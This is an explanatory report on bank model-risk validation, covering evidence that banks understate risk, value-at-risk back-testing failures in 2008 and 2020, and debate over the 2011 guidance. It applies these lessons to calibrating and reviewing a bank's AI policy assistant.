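Studies of US banks also suggest that banks understate risk when they are short of capital. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan and found that those with less capital reported lower risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that after a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported value at risk more often in the next quarter. A 2014 draft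 by Begley and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity led to three times as many of these excess losses. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when informative risk figures mattered most.

According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a bank deciding whether to misreport under market-risk rules weighs holding less capital now against penalties later if the supervisor detects the misreporting. For the policy assistant, the random audit creates the chance of detection, without which the developers would face no penalty for overstating confidence.

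### Value at risk before and during the financial crisis

Banks' value-at-risk figures were usually too high, which would not be expected if banks always gained from reporting low risk. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily figures of five large US banks with their trading results from the early 2000s through the financial crisis.

| Period | Days with an exception | Per 250 days |
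|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1% | 2.5 |
| Before June 2007 | Close to zero at most banks | Close to zero |
| Crisis, three banks | 2.7% to 4% | 7 to 10 |
| Crisis, the other two | 5% and 10% | About 12 and 25 |

Before the crisis, the banks' average value at risk was about twice as large as it needed to be, partly because they counted fees as trading profit, which made losses look smaller. During the crisis, value at risk rose far too slowly. The banks estimated it from one to five years of market history and updated that history about a month late on average, so the quiet years kept the estimates low.

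Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. Nearly all the exceptions came in the crisis, but a validator who looked only at the total could have passed those four models. An annual calibration figure for the policy assistant could hide a bad period in the same way. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 95% of the time for ten months and 65% of the time for the two months after a change of model, the average is still 90%. The bank should plot the results by date as well as by confidence level.

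O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a much simpler standard volatility model that used only each bank's past daily profits and losses. It was more accurate than the banks' own models in both periods, and its exceptions in the crisis did not cluster. However, the banks' figures were generally better at predicting the size of the next day's profit or loss. Their models contained useful information but attached the wrong probability to it, like a language model with good discrimination and poor calibration. A validator who replaced such a model with the simple benchmark would improve calibration but lose some of that information, so it may be better to try correcting the model's output first.

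Other banks had the same problem. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found that seven large international banks overstated their value at risk before and after the crisis, and that simple volatility models performed much better than the banks' own. In a later study of large US banks, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) also found that the figures became too cautious again after the crisis. The 2011 guidance applied during most of those post-crisis years, so it did not produce well-calibrated trading models, though supervisors may mind overstated risk much less than understated risk.

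### The market crash of March 2020

The pandemic tested the trading models again, nine years after the guidance. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine systemically important banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. With correct models, they would have averaged about 0.6 each. The Risk.net article *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* reports that losses at the largest US banks were more than four times the value at risk on some days.

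Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, asked whether improved models would have done better. They ran several standard models on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model had six exceptions, about as many as the banks' models had on far more complicated portfolios. The researchers concluded that extraordinary markets were the main cause of the exceptions and that the models had no major fault.

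The comparison is a fair way to judge the model builders, but the risk figures were still wrong. It also shows how much up-to-date data can help. A model that refitted its parameters daily or every two weeks had six exceptions, one that kept its 2019 parameters had nine, and one that also received its data a week late had eleven. Even the best had ten times as many exceptions as it should have, because the market had begun reacting more strongly to recent shocks than the fitted parameters implied.

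US regulators then excluded all exceptions from March 6 to March 27 from the banks' back-tests. Counting them would have raised banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion. The exclusion was reasonable because a sudden rise in capital requirements during a crash can force banks to sell assets and make the crash worse.

A bank has no such reason to exclude the policy assistant's bad weeks. Suppose the government launches an emergency loan scheme and the assistant starts giving wrong answers about it at 90% confidence. If tests showed that every other vendor's model did just as badly, the bank would have a reason not to change vendor, but officers would still be relying on a false percentage. The bank should block those questions or remove the percentage until it has marked enough answers about the scheme.

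### Evidence of benefit

In the German study, the same banks' default estimates for loans still under the old capital rules did not show the same downward bias. Banks could therefore estimate default risk reasonably well when the estimates did not affect their capital requirements. Supervisors also delayed approval for portfolios whose models gave unsatisfactory results, so the reviews had some effect. The study does not measure how much worse those models would have been without the reviews.

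Supervision in general also appears to have value to investors. Bisetti (2023) compared banks that came under lighter Federal Reserve supervision after a policy change with banks that did not. The market value of the less supervised banks fell by 1% relative to the book value of their assets, and the value of their shares fell by 7% relative to book equity. This result concerns supervision as a whole and share prices, so it doesn't show whether annual validation or an independent reviewer reduces model error.

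None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2011 guidance. The German banks were under different rules, and the US trading studies have no comparison group of similar banks without the guidance. The FDIC did not adopt the guidance until 2017, so a researcher could compare FDIC-supervised banks with other US banks before and after 2011 and 2017. But many FDIC-supervised banks are small and use few models, which would make the comparison difficult.

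There is better evidence that particular checks work than that the whole system does. Back-testing revealed the model failures of 2007 to 2009 and 2020, and simple benchmarks helped researchers tell whether a model was bad or the outcome could not have been forecast. However, the checks did not reliably get the models corrected in time.

### The cost of the 2011 guidance

Banks complained that the guidance took too much work for what it achieved. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, called independent review of validation "increasingly burdensome" in a letter to the White House, especially for simple or low-risk models. It wanted examiners to focus more on the harm a model might do and less on whether a bank had reproduced every detail of a control framework. It also said uncertainty about the rules could lead banks to delay or avoid even low-risk uses of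 AI.

The association described the guidance as an effective foundation for managing model risk and did not ask for it to be abolished. But banks, especially smaller ones, struggled to get information about AI models from vendors, a problem their own validators can't solve. The association therefore asked regulators to use their existing power to examine vendors that refused to provide it.

When the agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, the OCC (2026) gave similar reasons. It wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and fit the work to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. It did not cite evidence that the old practices had failed to reduce errors, or an estimate of what they had cost.

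The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes the opposing view. It accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly and slowed their adoption, but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. Before 2008, it says, banks relied on models that were confidently wrong and that nobody challenged enough. It also warns about governance that exists only on paper, such as an unenforced policy against unapproved AI tools. The OCC examiner framework now fills part of the gap.

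The JPMorgan case supports the complaint about checklists, since the bank's reviewers approved the model. But it is also evidence against lighter review, which would not have given the reviewers what they needed: more time, better tests and enough standing to resist the traders.

Exempting low-risk models is a reasonable way to free up time for closer review of the important ones, but it makes the risk rating another number that people have a reason to keep low. If a low rating exempts the policy assistant from independent review, its developers will tend to describe it as a search tool for the manual. Someone outside the team should decide whether that description is right.
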